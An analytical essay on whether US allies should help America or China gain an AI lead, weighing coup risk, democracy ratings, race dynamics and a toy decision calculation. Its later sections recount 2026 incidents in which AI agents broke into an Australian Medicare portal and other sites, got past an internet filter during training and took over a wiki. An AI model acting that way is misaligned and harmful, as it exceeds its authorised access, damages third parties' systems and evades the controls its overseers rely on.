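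The difficulty is that presidents and chief executives would have to adopt rules meant to restrain themselves. *AI-enabled coups* argues that almost everyone powerful has a reason to agree now, because nobody yet knows who would be in a position to stage a coup. That is plausible for a general who fears a rival, but less so for a leader who already expects to win. The argument also depends on AI capabilities that may arrive slowly or unevenly, in which case courts and parliaments would have time to adapt. One commenter in the paper's online discussion argues that someone who relied on AI to seize power could not easily use people to supervise it, so a system with aims of its own could take power instead.

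The argument also affects what kind of American lead an ally should want. The single government-led project that Aschenbrenner expects might lengthen the lead, but it would also give one organisation exclusive access and leave the government with one supplier, which are two of the conditions that make a coup easier. A lead spread over several competing companies would be less efficient but carry less risk of a coup.

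### What the democracy indices measure

This matters to an ally mainly because American institutions are not certain to hold. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that three organisations that rate democracies every year all lowered the American score for 2025, but by very different amounts.

| Rating | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
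|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House, Freedom in the World | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, asks scholars and other country experts to score hundreds of features of a political system, usually with five or more people rating each one. Its liberal index gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, find the steepest American decline in these checks. Their measure of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. They no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, though they still count it as an electoral one.

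*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by the American pro-democracy group Freedom House, gives the United States 32 of 40 points for political rights and 49 of 60 for civil liberties, a total of 81 out of 100. The points cover many rights, most of which Americans still have. China's total is 9. An ally that fears American decline should keep that gap in mind.

The White House rejects V-Dem's result. A spokeswoman quoted in The Public's Radio's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds* called V-Dem "irrelevant" and "blatantly biased". The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng make a more careful criticism. They argue that measures requiring less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, show little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy, and that experts may simply have become gloomier. V-Dem researchers reply that such measures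 also involve judgement and leave out much of what democracy means.

The criticism has some merit for the United States, since academics who feel under attack from an administration may rate it harshly. V-Dem puts the American score between 0.51 and 0.62, a range meant to have a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. The report's claim that the speed of the decline is "unprecedented in modern history" is also too strong. V-Dem's own data contain 36 larger one-year drops since 1789, the largest in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

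But much of the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He also dismissed the inspectors general, who look for abuse inside the government, at 17 or more agencies. More than 300,000 federal employees left that year. A government can evidently lose many experienced officials even without AI, and it would have less reason to keep them if AI could do their jobs.

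Allies' scores on V-Dem's index have also fallen. Between 2015 and 2025, Britain's dropped from 0.79 to 0.69 and Italy's from 0.79 to 0.64. Both countries still rank above the United States, but an adviser in London or Rome can't assume that their own country is the stable partner.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for the mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label it a supply-chain risk, which could also cost it business with defence contractors. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this as a threat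 to destroy Anthropic. The measure went well beyond changing suppliers, though destroying the company was presumably not the stated aim.

The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, and it made a serious argument that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should decide how the military operates. Most people would object if a missile manufacturer claimed a veto over targets. But "lawful" covers a great deal here. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. Until recently they lacked the staff to study those records for millions of people, and AI removes that limit without any change in the law.

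OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said that it included similar limits. Competition between companies weakened one supplier's refusal by giving the government an alternative. It also kept any single company's model from becoming the only one inside the military, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public stand. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case continued. The courts gave Anthropic some protection, but a smaller company might not have survived long enough to benefit from it.

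For allies, the most important detail is that the exceptions Anthropic sought would not have protected their people from surveillance, even if the company had won completely. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans and said that it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. An ally whose security depends on the limits American companies set for themselves should check whether those limits also protect foreigners.

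In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to self-police. An auditor could in principle look for secret loyalties in a company's models. But the accord doesn't settle the issue, because no court can enforce it and it covers the companies' conduct, not what a president may order them to do. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees it.

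### Courts, states and the midterm elections

Nord and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 lawsuits against the Trump administration. One of the most important for allies concerned tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used gave him no power to impose many of them. He responded with a 10 percent global tariff under a different law, so the ruling limited his power but exporters in Germany and Japan still faced tariffs.

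The Supreme Court's ruling on the National Guard bears more directly on coups. In December 2025 the Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Illinois over the governor's objections, and he then withdrew troops from several cities. The ruling worked because the government obeyed it, and because any officer who later received an unlawful order would have known it was unlawful. An automated force would offer the same protection only if its developers had built it to follow court rulings even when its operators commanded otherwise.

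The states also make it harder for anyone to control the whole country, because they run elections and have their own police. They pass their own AI laws too. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers, which would help if an employee discovered a hidden loyalty in a model. Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so this protection may not last.

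The strongest evidence that the American system still corrects itself came on 3 November 2026, when the governing party lost both chambers of Congress. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports at least 54 Senate seats for the Democrats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. They won in states as conservative as Texas and Kansas. In an exit poll cited in *Big setback as Trump loses control of both House and Senate* (Pulse Uganda, 2026), 70 percent of voters wanted Congress to check the president more strongly. *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results and that Democrats were projected to hold most governorships for the first time since 2010.

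V-Dem had rated American elections as sound even while it lowered the rest of the country's score, but those ratings dated from 2024 because it reassesses elections only when a country holds one. The November elections support that part of its assessment. The United States did well on the test Little and Meng prefer, which is whether governments lose elections and leave office.

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, can investigate the administration, reject its nominees and deny it funding, as The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) partly sets out. But it can't easily pass laws the president opposes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote, so the Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and up to 13 in the Senate. Supporters of a statute limiting the military's use of AI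 would have to win over members of Trump's party or wait for another president.

The midterms also tested American institutions while they still depended on people. Volunteers counted ballots, local officials certified the totals, and soldiers did not intervene. The result is good evidence that these checks work at 2026 levels of AI, but much weaker evidence that they would work if one office could direct AI systems that do most of the government's work.

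### Whether one-party rule could become permanent

China has fewer checks on power to lose than the United States. The Communist Party already commands the army, the courts and the press, and in 2018 it removed the presidency's two-term limit, which had encouraged leaders to step down. The main remaining restraint on Xi is the threat from other insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied about 300 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders removed more than two thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth.

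AI could reduce the danger a ruler faces from insiders. He could use it to analyse every general's messages and movements for signs of a plot, and eventually give the most important weapons to machines that no general could turn against him. Xi has removed many senior officers in recent years, which suggests that he doesn't trust the people he now depends on. AI might also solve the succession problem that has troubled most dictatorships. A system could go on enforcing a dead leader's instructions, and its operators could compare each copy with the original to prevent any change.

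Some people are more hopeful because the Party is suspicious of anything it doesn't control. They think China would slow down or shut off a dangerous system sooner than the United States, where private companies build the models and politicians hesitate to interfere. In 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. They argue that a party that would not tolerate an outspoken billionaire is unlikely to welcome a superintelligence it cannot command.

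This is a reasonable argument about the danger that AI escapes everyone's control. It doesn't lessen the other danger, because a party that insists on controlling AI will want obedient systems, and those could keep it in power permanently. The two claims about the Party are compatible, and a well-controlled Chinese superintelligence might be the worst outcome for anyone who hoped that China would change.

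An AI system that obeyed Xi personally would threaten the other members of the Politburo before it threatened anyone abroad, so they might insist that several people approve its use. Davidson and his co-authors think politicians in a democracy would accept safeguards for the same reason. Collective control would make a personal dictatorship less likely, but the Party would keep its monopoly on power.

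### How long correction takes

One-party states can sometimes correct their mistakes, although supporters of an American lead often argue that only democracies can. After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party abandoned much of his economic policy, and in December 2022 it ended most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of street protests. Taiwan went from one-party rule to free elections without a war. But these corrections depended on a leader's death or on pressure from people whose cooperation the government needed. If AI removed both of these routes to change, allied democracies under a Chinese lead would also lose the chance that China might one day become more like them.

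Good evidence supports the first half. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 stayed Free for the next two decades. Poland and Brazil replaced governments that had been weakening their institutions. But Poland took eight years to do so, and Nord and colleagues find that it still hasn't returned to its 2015 level of democracy. In Zambia, a new government began to restore democracy in 2021 but has since started to reverse that progress.

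The table shows how a small yearly risk adds up. One row uses a rate of about 0.7 percent a year, which is the average risk if 11 of 87 countries lost their Free status in 20 years. The other rows use higher rates, which are illustrations and not estimates for the United States.

| Yearly chance of lasting democratic failure | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
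| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The rate of 0.7 percent a year may be too high, because some of the 11 countries may have recovered, and because poor or young democracies are more fragile than old, rich ones like the United States. It may also be too low, because none of those countries had AI that could replace soldiers and officials. If the rate were 5 percent a year, an ally that tied itself to the United States for ten years would face about a 40 percent chance that the United States would stop being a democracy in that time.

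The speed of AI progress matters as much as the yearly risk. American voters can change Congress every two years and the president every four. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold between one congressional election and the next. A leader who began replacing officials with AI soon after an election might have replaced many of them before voters could respond. Voters could still correct him, but only while the vote count, the courts and the army depended on people who would accept the result.

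The longer the lead, the more allies depend on the leading country staying as it is. If the United States led by six months, allies could turn to other suppliers fairly soon, but with the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, they might have to wait for the next American election. If no rival could catch up, their freedom would depend entirely on Americans correcting their own government. Forethought calls a dominant United States a single point of failure for this reason, though it acknowledges that a world with several strong powers would be more likely to go to war.

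A correction that comes in time for Americans may still come too late for an ally. A new president can restore access to a model in a day, but cannot give Taiwan back its chip factories if the previous president let China take the island, or quickly rebuild a Canadian industry that closed because it lost access to AI for four years.

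## Whether either lead would be safe

A leading country could accidentally harm an ally without ever trying to pressure it. Before dawn on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. This one was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

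The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, so the direct harm was slight. But the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody in Australia noticed the break-in.

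| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
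| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The Australian government was slow too. Its officials rated the incident "low" in impact, and the news took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. But OpenAI caused most of the delay. The company found the breach only because it was rechecking old test and training runs after a July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. It then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia.

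By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. That day its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

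Australia's alliance with the United States did not protect it from this incident, and avoiding American AI would not have done so either, because the agent came in over the open internet. Australia is now considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. But tougher AI laws could add to the strain on relations with Washington, according to experts cited in Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). An ally harmed by an American accident could therefore strain its relations with the United States further by trying to prevent another.

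### The case against racing

Several scholars argue that a race between the United States and China would probably lead to much worse accidents, and that even the winner would regret it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two premises that supporters of a race already accept: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that anyone who believes both should expect a race to bring war, loss of control and concentrated power.

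The argument about war is that China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, if success would cancel out China's nuclear deterrent. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. China could fail to understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the premise. The project could stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China could believe that it might still win, but then the race is close and America may lose it. This argument matters particularly to allies because most of the advanced chip factories that China might target are in Taiwan, and others are in South Korea and Japan.

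**Loss of control** is a risk under the same premises. A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if it stopped obeying its developers. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is. They argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and that such fast growth would also leave developers the least time to check what they had built.

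If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, so America could lose its democracy even if it won a race meant to protect it. Racing would make this worse because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave out the public and its representatives.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list more dangers, including a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in social collapse and a gradual handover of decisions to AI by people trying to keep up with competitors. They point out that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. To take invented numbers, five independent risks of 5 percent each would give a 23 percent chance of at least one disaster. That chance would be lower if the risks came largely from a common cause, and they partly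 do, because all of them shrink if AGI proves much harder to build than its developers expect.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a more recent paper by the same two philosophers and a colleague, gives more attention to miscalculation. It names war, loss of control and being overtaken by the rival as the three dangers, and leaves out concentrated power. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure AI, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. A state falling behind might let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system, designed to allow a nuclear response even if the leadership had been killed, is a partial precedent.

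The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. This seems right, so better evidence about what AI can do would reduce the danger only if leaders believed it.

### What each side would have to believe

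Supporters of racing tend to treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to race. The table shows how the two differ. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who stress that only their order matters. The trust dilemma numbers are invented, with a lower value for racing to account for the risks of war and loss of control.

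| Outcome | Value to the United States in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to the United States in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, America does better by racing whatever China does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if China races. In the trust dilemma, America should race if China races but hold back if China does, because holding back then scores 3 and racing only 2.5. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet only if the chance that China will do the same is above two thirds. Inspections would help by raising that chance, while boasting about an unstoppable American lead would make China think America less likely to hold back.

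Much therefore depends on whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to, and if they are right, an American race could provoke the rivalry that was supposed to justify it. But some Chinese companies want AGI, and Beijing's priorities could change.

*The Manhattan Trap* makes a narrow case against racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue from their opponents' premises, including that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. If it would not be, much of the argument for racing fails, and so does much of their own argument about war. They also say that America can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so an ally could accept everything in the paper and still want American companies to have the best chips and models.

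Their optimism about inspections now looks less justified. They expected a superintelligence project to be as easy to tell from civilian AI as a bomb factory is from a hospital's X-ray department. In 2026 the strongest models are commercial products, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, possibly inside the same data centre.

### Whether a wide lead buys caution

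Supporters of an American lead, such as Aschenbrenner, reply that a wide enough lead would leave time for caution. Some add that slowing down early achieves little, because researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them. That is a good reason to build a stronger model than today's, but it hardly justifies hurrying on to the next one, since a developer that pauses can still study its newest model.

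This argument tends to leave out a risk of a wide lead. A rival that is close behind has less reason to attack, because it may still win. A wider gap gives the leader more time for safety work, but it also gives the rival more reason to use force while it still can. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits at that point, but China would have to trust the offer just as it was losing the means to enforce it.

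The events of 2026 offer evidence of whether a leader will use its lead to slow down. American models were six or seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and American companies did sometimes slow down. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

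Anthropic also slowed down after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses count in favour of the supporters' argument. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a six-and-a-half-month lead, so a company can evidently stop for a while without losing the lead to China. But the companies stopped because their agents had already attacked or escaped, and no one had decided in advance to use part of the lead for safety.

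The lead over China may also matter less for safety than the gap between American companies. OpenAI's closest competitor is Anthropic, and a national lead of six months gives neither company time to slow down if the other is a few weeks behind. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it weakened that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the claim that a close race discourages caution, but keeping chips from China would not widen either company's lead over the other.

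Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to see the problem this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other two steps need competitors or governments to take part.

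A president could solve the competitors' problem by holding every American company to the same limits, and with a wide national lead the country would lose less by doing so. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump in late September as saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, and perhaps a year and a half, roughly twice what the usual measures show. He believed the country had that much time to spare and still chose not to use any of it for caution. A later president might choose differently, but for now an ally that helps widen the lead has no assurance that the extra months will make anyone safer.

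### Whether Beijing would brake sooner

The hope that the Chinese Communist Party would stop a dangerous system sooner than Washington rests partly on remarks by Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics at the University of California, San Diego. In Patel's interview *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih paraphrases a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology, said that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih thinks China's leaders fear that someone, perhaps even inside the Party, will use AI to take power from it.

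He expects the Party to place people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has them, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can shut down its systems. The motive is to protect the Party's power, but that doesn't make an emergency stop less effective.

When Patel asked what would make these people act, Shih's example was material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than the censors could remove it. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, an agent doing dull research on health spending got into a foreign server, and even its developer took weeks to notice. A team trained to catch subversive content might miss such an agent, or might see it and not mind, since the Party's authority was never at risk.

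Shih himself gives other reasons for doubt. He says that Xi personally cares a great deal about beating the United States and purges officials he sees dragging their feet. Hardly anyone dares to disagree with Xi in the small groups where he now settles policy. The leadership was enthusiastic about DeepSeek's success and encouraged companies to adopt its models quickly. An official who wanted to stop a promising system would have to justify to Xi letting China fall further behind.

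Fear of passing on bad news could keep China's leaders from learning that an AI project was dangerous and needed to be stopped. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about an illness resembling SARS. He died of Covid-19 the next month, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only in March. A Chinese engineer who found that a model was deceiving its testers could tell a superior, but the superior might have promised results to someone higher up and so have reason not to pass the report on. Going to the press would be even more dangerous, and foreign governments would probably be among the last to hear of the problem.

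American companies keep secrets too. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but the accusation was about executives. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said there was not yet a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

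Afterwards, OpenAI's employees talked to a news agency, journalists published what they said, and a foreign parliament questioned one of the company's senior executives in public. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer facing the same scrutiny. All the accidents described here involve American companies, but that could be because Chinese agents cause fewer accidents or because the outside world doesn't hear about the ones they cause. Under a Chinese lead, an ally would have trouble finding out which explanation is right.

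Washington can also stop a model quickly when it fears misuse by foreigners. The directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down two models in an evening, as fast as anything Shih expects from Beijing. But the American government has been much less willing to slow its own companies. Beijing also talks more readily about common rules. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in November 2025 Xi was already promoting WAICO as a body that could set them, while the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

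Shih's account is a reason to think that China would be less reckless in the lead than many Americans assume. It is less reassuring for Australia or Japan, because the Party would stop a system to protect itself, and an accident abroad might not threaten the Party. Stopping a system also requires knowing that something has gone wrong. On present evidence, outsiders are more likely to learn of a failure in America than in China, though in the Medicare case Australians still had to wait for the company to tell them.

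### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about these dangers. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, says the channel is meant to help calm serious incidents and that the next exchange was due by November. The announcement gave no date for the channel to open and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share.

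The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and it named the talks accordingly. Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Pakistan's Express Tribune. Washington uses "super intelligence" loosely, so the difference may mean little. Trump's remarks that weekend mattered more. He said he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because a country in the lead doesn't share. An incident channel can work without the two countries sharing models, but they have to be willing to admit what went wrong.

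Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules differ, because a drone boat that fired on a patrol vessel without human involvement would break the first but might not break the second.

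The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. His statement is compatible with Bessent's version but does not commit either army to anything. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report that names no source for the claim, says that Trump favours wider cooperation on AI, which would be a change from September.

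If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than what President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would be worth having, but neither side has said how it would check the other's compliance, and a missile looks the same from the outside whether or not an officer has to approve the launch.

Washington tightened its rules on chips and remote computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, but insisted that this competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true in a calm year, but the understanding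 would matter most in a crisis over Taiwan, when each side would have the strongest reason to suspect the other of cheating.

No ally took part in these talks. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada all belong to APEC, but the meeting in Shenzhen was between the American and Chinese presidents. Allies can still benefit from what the two powers agree on. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 made an accidental nuclear war less likely for everyone in Europe, although it didn't connect to any European ally. An AI channel could do the same for Japan, where American bases would be among the first targets if a faulty system started a war.

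The channel would be less useful for an accident like the one in Australia. Such a breach might not count as a serious incident between the United States and China. If it did, the news would go to Beijing, and the announced terms give the Australian government no right to be told.

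## Weighing the two leads for a particular country

Ministers in Tokyo, Ottawa and The Hague have to make decisions about chips, models and export rules before anyone knows how a dominant AI power would behave. They can use a simple calculation to see which beliefs would justify helping America to lead. All the inputs below are invented for illustration, and readers can redo the sums with their own.

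### The calculation

The comparison covers three worlds. In the first, the United States has a lead large enough to override an ally's decisions if it wants to. In the second, China has such a lead. In the third, the contested world, neither country dominates. A world with a restrained leader, one that leaves the ally's decisions alone, scores 100. A world with an unrestrained leader scores 0, as does one in which people have lost control of AI.

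Let r be the chance that the leader is restrained, and x the chance that people lose control of AI under its lead:

Value of a lead = (1 − x) × r × 100

A contested world has its own chance of losing control, y. If people keep control there, its value is C, which is below 100 because the two powers would still compete and might go to war:

Value of a contested world = (1 − y) × C

Suppose x is 0.15, y is 0.05 and C is 60. In this example, the risk is higher under a lead because a country would probably need systems far more powerful than today's to dominate.

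| World | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| American lead, r = 0.7 | 0.85 × 0.7 × 100 | 59.5 |
| American lead, r = 0.6 | 0.85 × 0.6 × 100 | 51 |
| Chinese lead, r = 0.3 | 0.85 × 0.3 × 100 | 25.5 |
| Contested world | 0.95 × 60 | 57 |

An American lead is better than the contested world only if American restraint, r, is above 57/85, or about 0.67. It is slightly better when r is 0.7 and worse when r is 0.6. But an American lead is better than a Chinese one whenever r is above 0.3. So an adviser who puts r between 0.3 and 0.67 should prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, and the contested world to both.

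Nobody can estimate American restraint precisely enough to tell 0.6 from 0.7. In the known cases, Washington has not withheld AI from an ally to win a concession, but it has refused to promise Europe continued access. Sensible people could choose different numbers based on that record.

Advisers who agreed on every probability could still disagree about what to do, because the scores are also open to dispute. An ally might think that even an unrestrained America would provide something valuable, such as protection from invasion. If that outcome scores 20 instead of 0, the break-even point falls to 0.59, and an American lead is just worth having at r = 0.6. But losing control of AI could kill everyone, which is much worse than being bullied. If that outcome scores −100, the break-even point rises to 0.79.

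### Japan and Canada

The value of a contested world to a country depends on where it is and whom it has to fear. Japan would still be next to China, which claims islands that Japan governs and has cut off some mineral supplies to Japan. If C is only 40 for Japan, the contested world scores 38 and the break-even point falls to 0.45.

Canada is far from China, and its most serious recent disputes have been with Washington. It would benefit from a world in which the United States still needed partners. If C is 65 for Canada, the contested world scores 61.75 and the break-even point is 0.73.

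At r = 0.6, an American lead scores 51 for both Japan and Canada, but only Japan should welcome it, even if the two countries' advisers agree completely about how Washington behaves.

r would probably also differ between allies. After a year of Chinese pressure, Japan might put Chinese restraint at 0.15, which reduces the value of a Chinese lead to 12.75. Portugal, which has no territorial dispute with Beijing, might choose 0.5, giving a Chinese lead a score of 42.5, still well below the 57 of a contested world.

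American restraint might also depend on the size of the lead. If Mearsheimer's theory is right, a dominant United States would need Japan less, so r could fall as the lead grew. Japan's break-even point is low, so r could fall some way before reaching it.

For Poland, C depends more on whether American troops would stay in Europe to deter Russia than on AI.

### Changing the risk of losing control

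The next table gives the break-even value of r for other values of x and y. An American lead is better than a contested world if r is above the number shown.

| Risk under a lead (x) | Risk in a contested world (y) | C = 60 | Japan, C = 40 | Canada, C = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

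If the two risks are equal, they cancel out and the break-even point is C divided by 100. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a wide lead leaves time for caution would rate the contested world as more dangerous, as in the third row. The last row suits someone who thinks, like Katzke and Futerman, that racing to dominate makes losing control likely.

With r at 0.6, Japan does better under an American lead in every row, but Canada does so only in the third row, and only slightly. A Canadian adviser therefore needs a view on AI safety before deciding whether to help Washington, while a Japanese adviser who accepts these values of C and r can decide without one.

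### How much an ally's help would change

An ally can usually make one of these outcomes only somewhat more likely, so the value of helping depends on how much the help changes the odds and which outcome it makes less likely.

Suppose the Netherlands could raise the chance of an American lead by five percentage points by tightening its controls on chipmaking machines. Half of that increase comes from a lower chance of a Chinese lead and half from a lower chance of a contested world. With r at 0.7, replacing a Chinese lead with an American one gains 34 points and replacing a contested world with one gains 2.5, an average of 18.25. The expected gain is five percent of that, or about 0.9 points. If the harm to the Netherlands from lost sales and Chinese retaliation is equivalent to 0.5 points, it should tighten the controls.

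If r is 0.6, an American lead scores 25.5 points higher than a Chinese lead but 6 points lower than a contested world. The average gain is 9.75 points, and five percent of that is 0.49 points, which is now less than the cost.

Few allies outside the chip supply chain have comparable influence. If New Zealand could shift the odds by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would gain about 0.002 points at r = 0.7, and almost any loss of trade with China would outweigh that.

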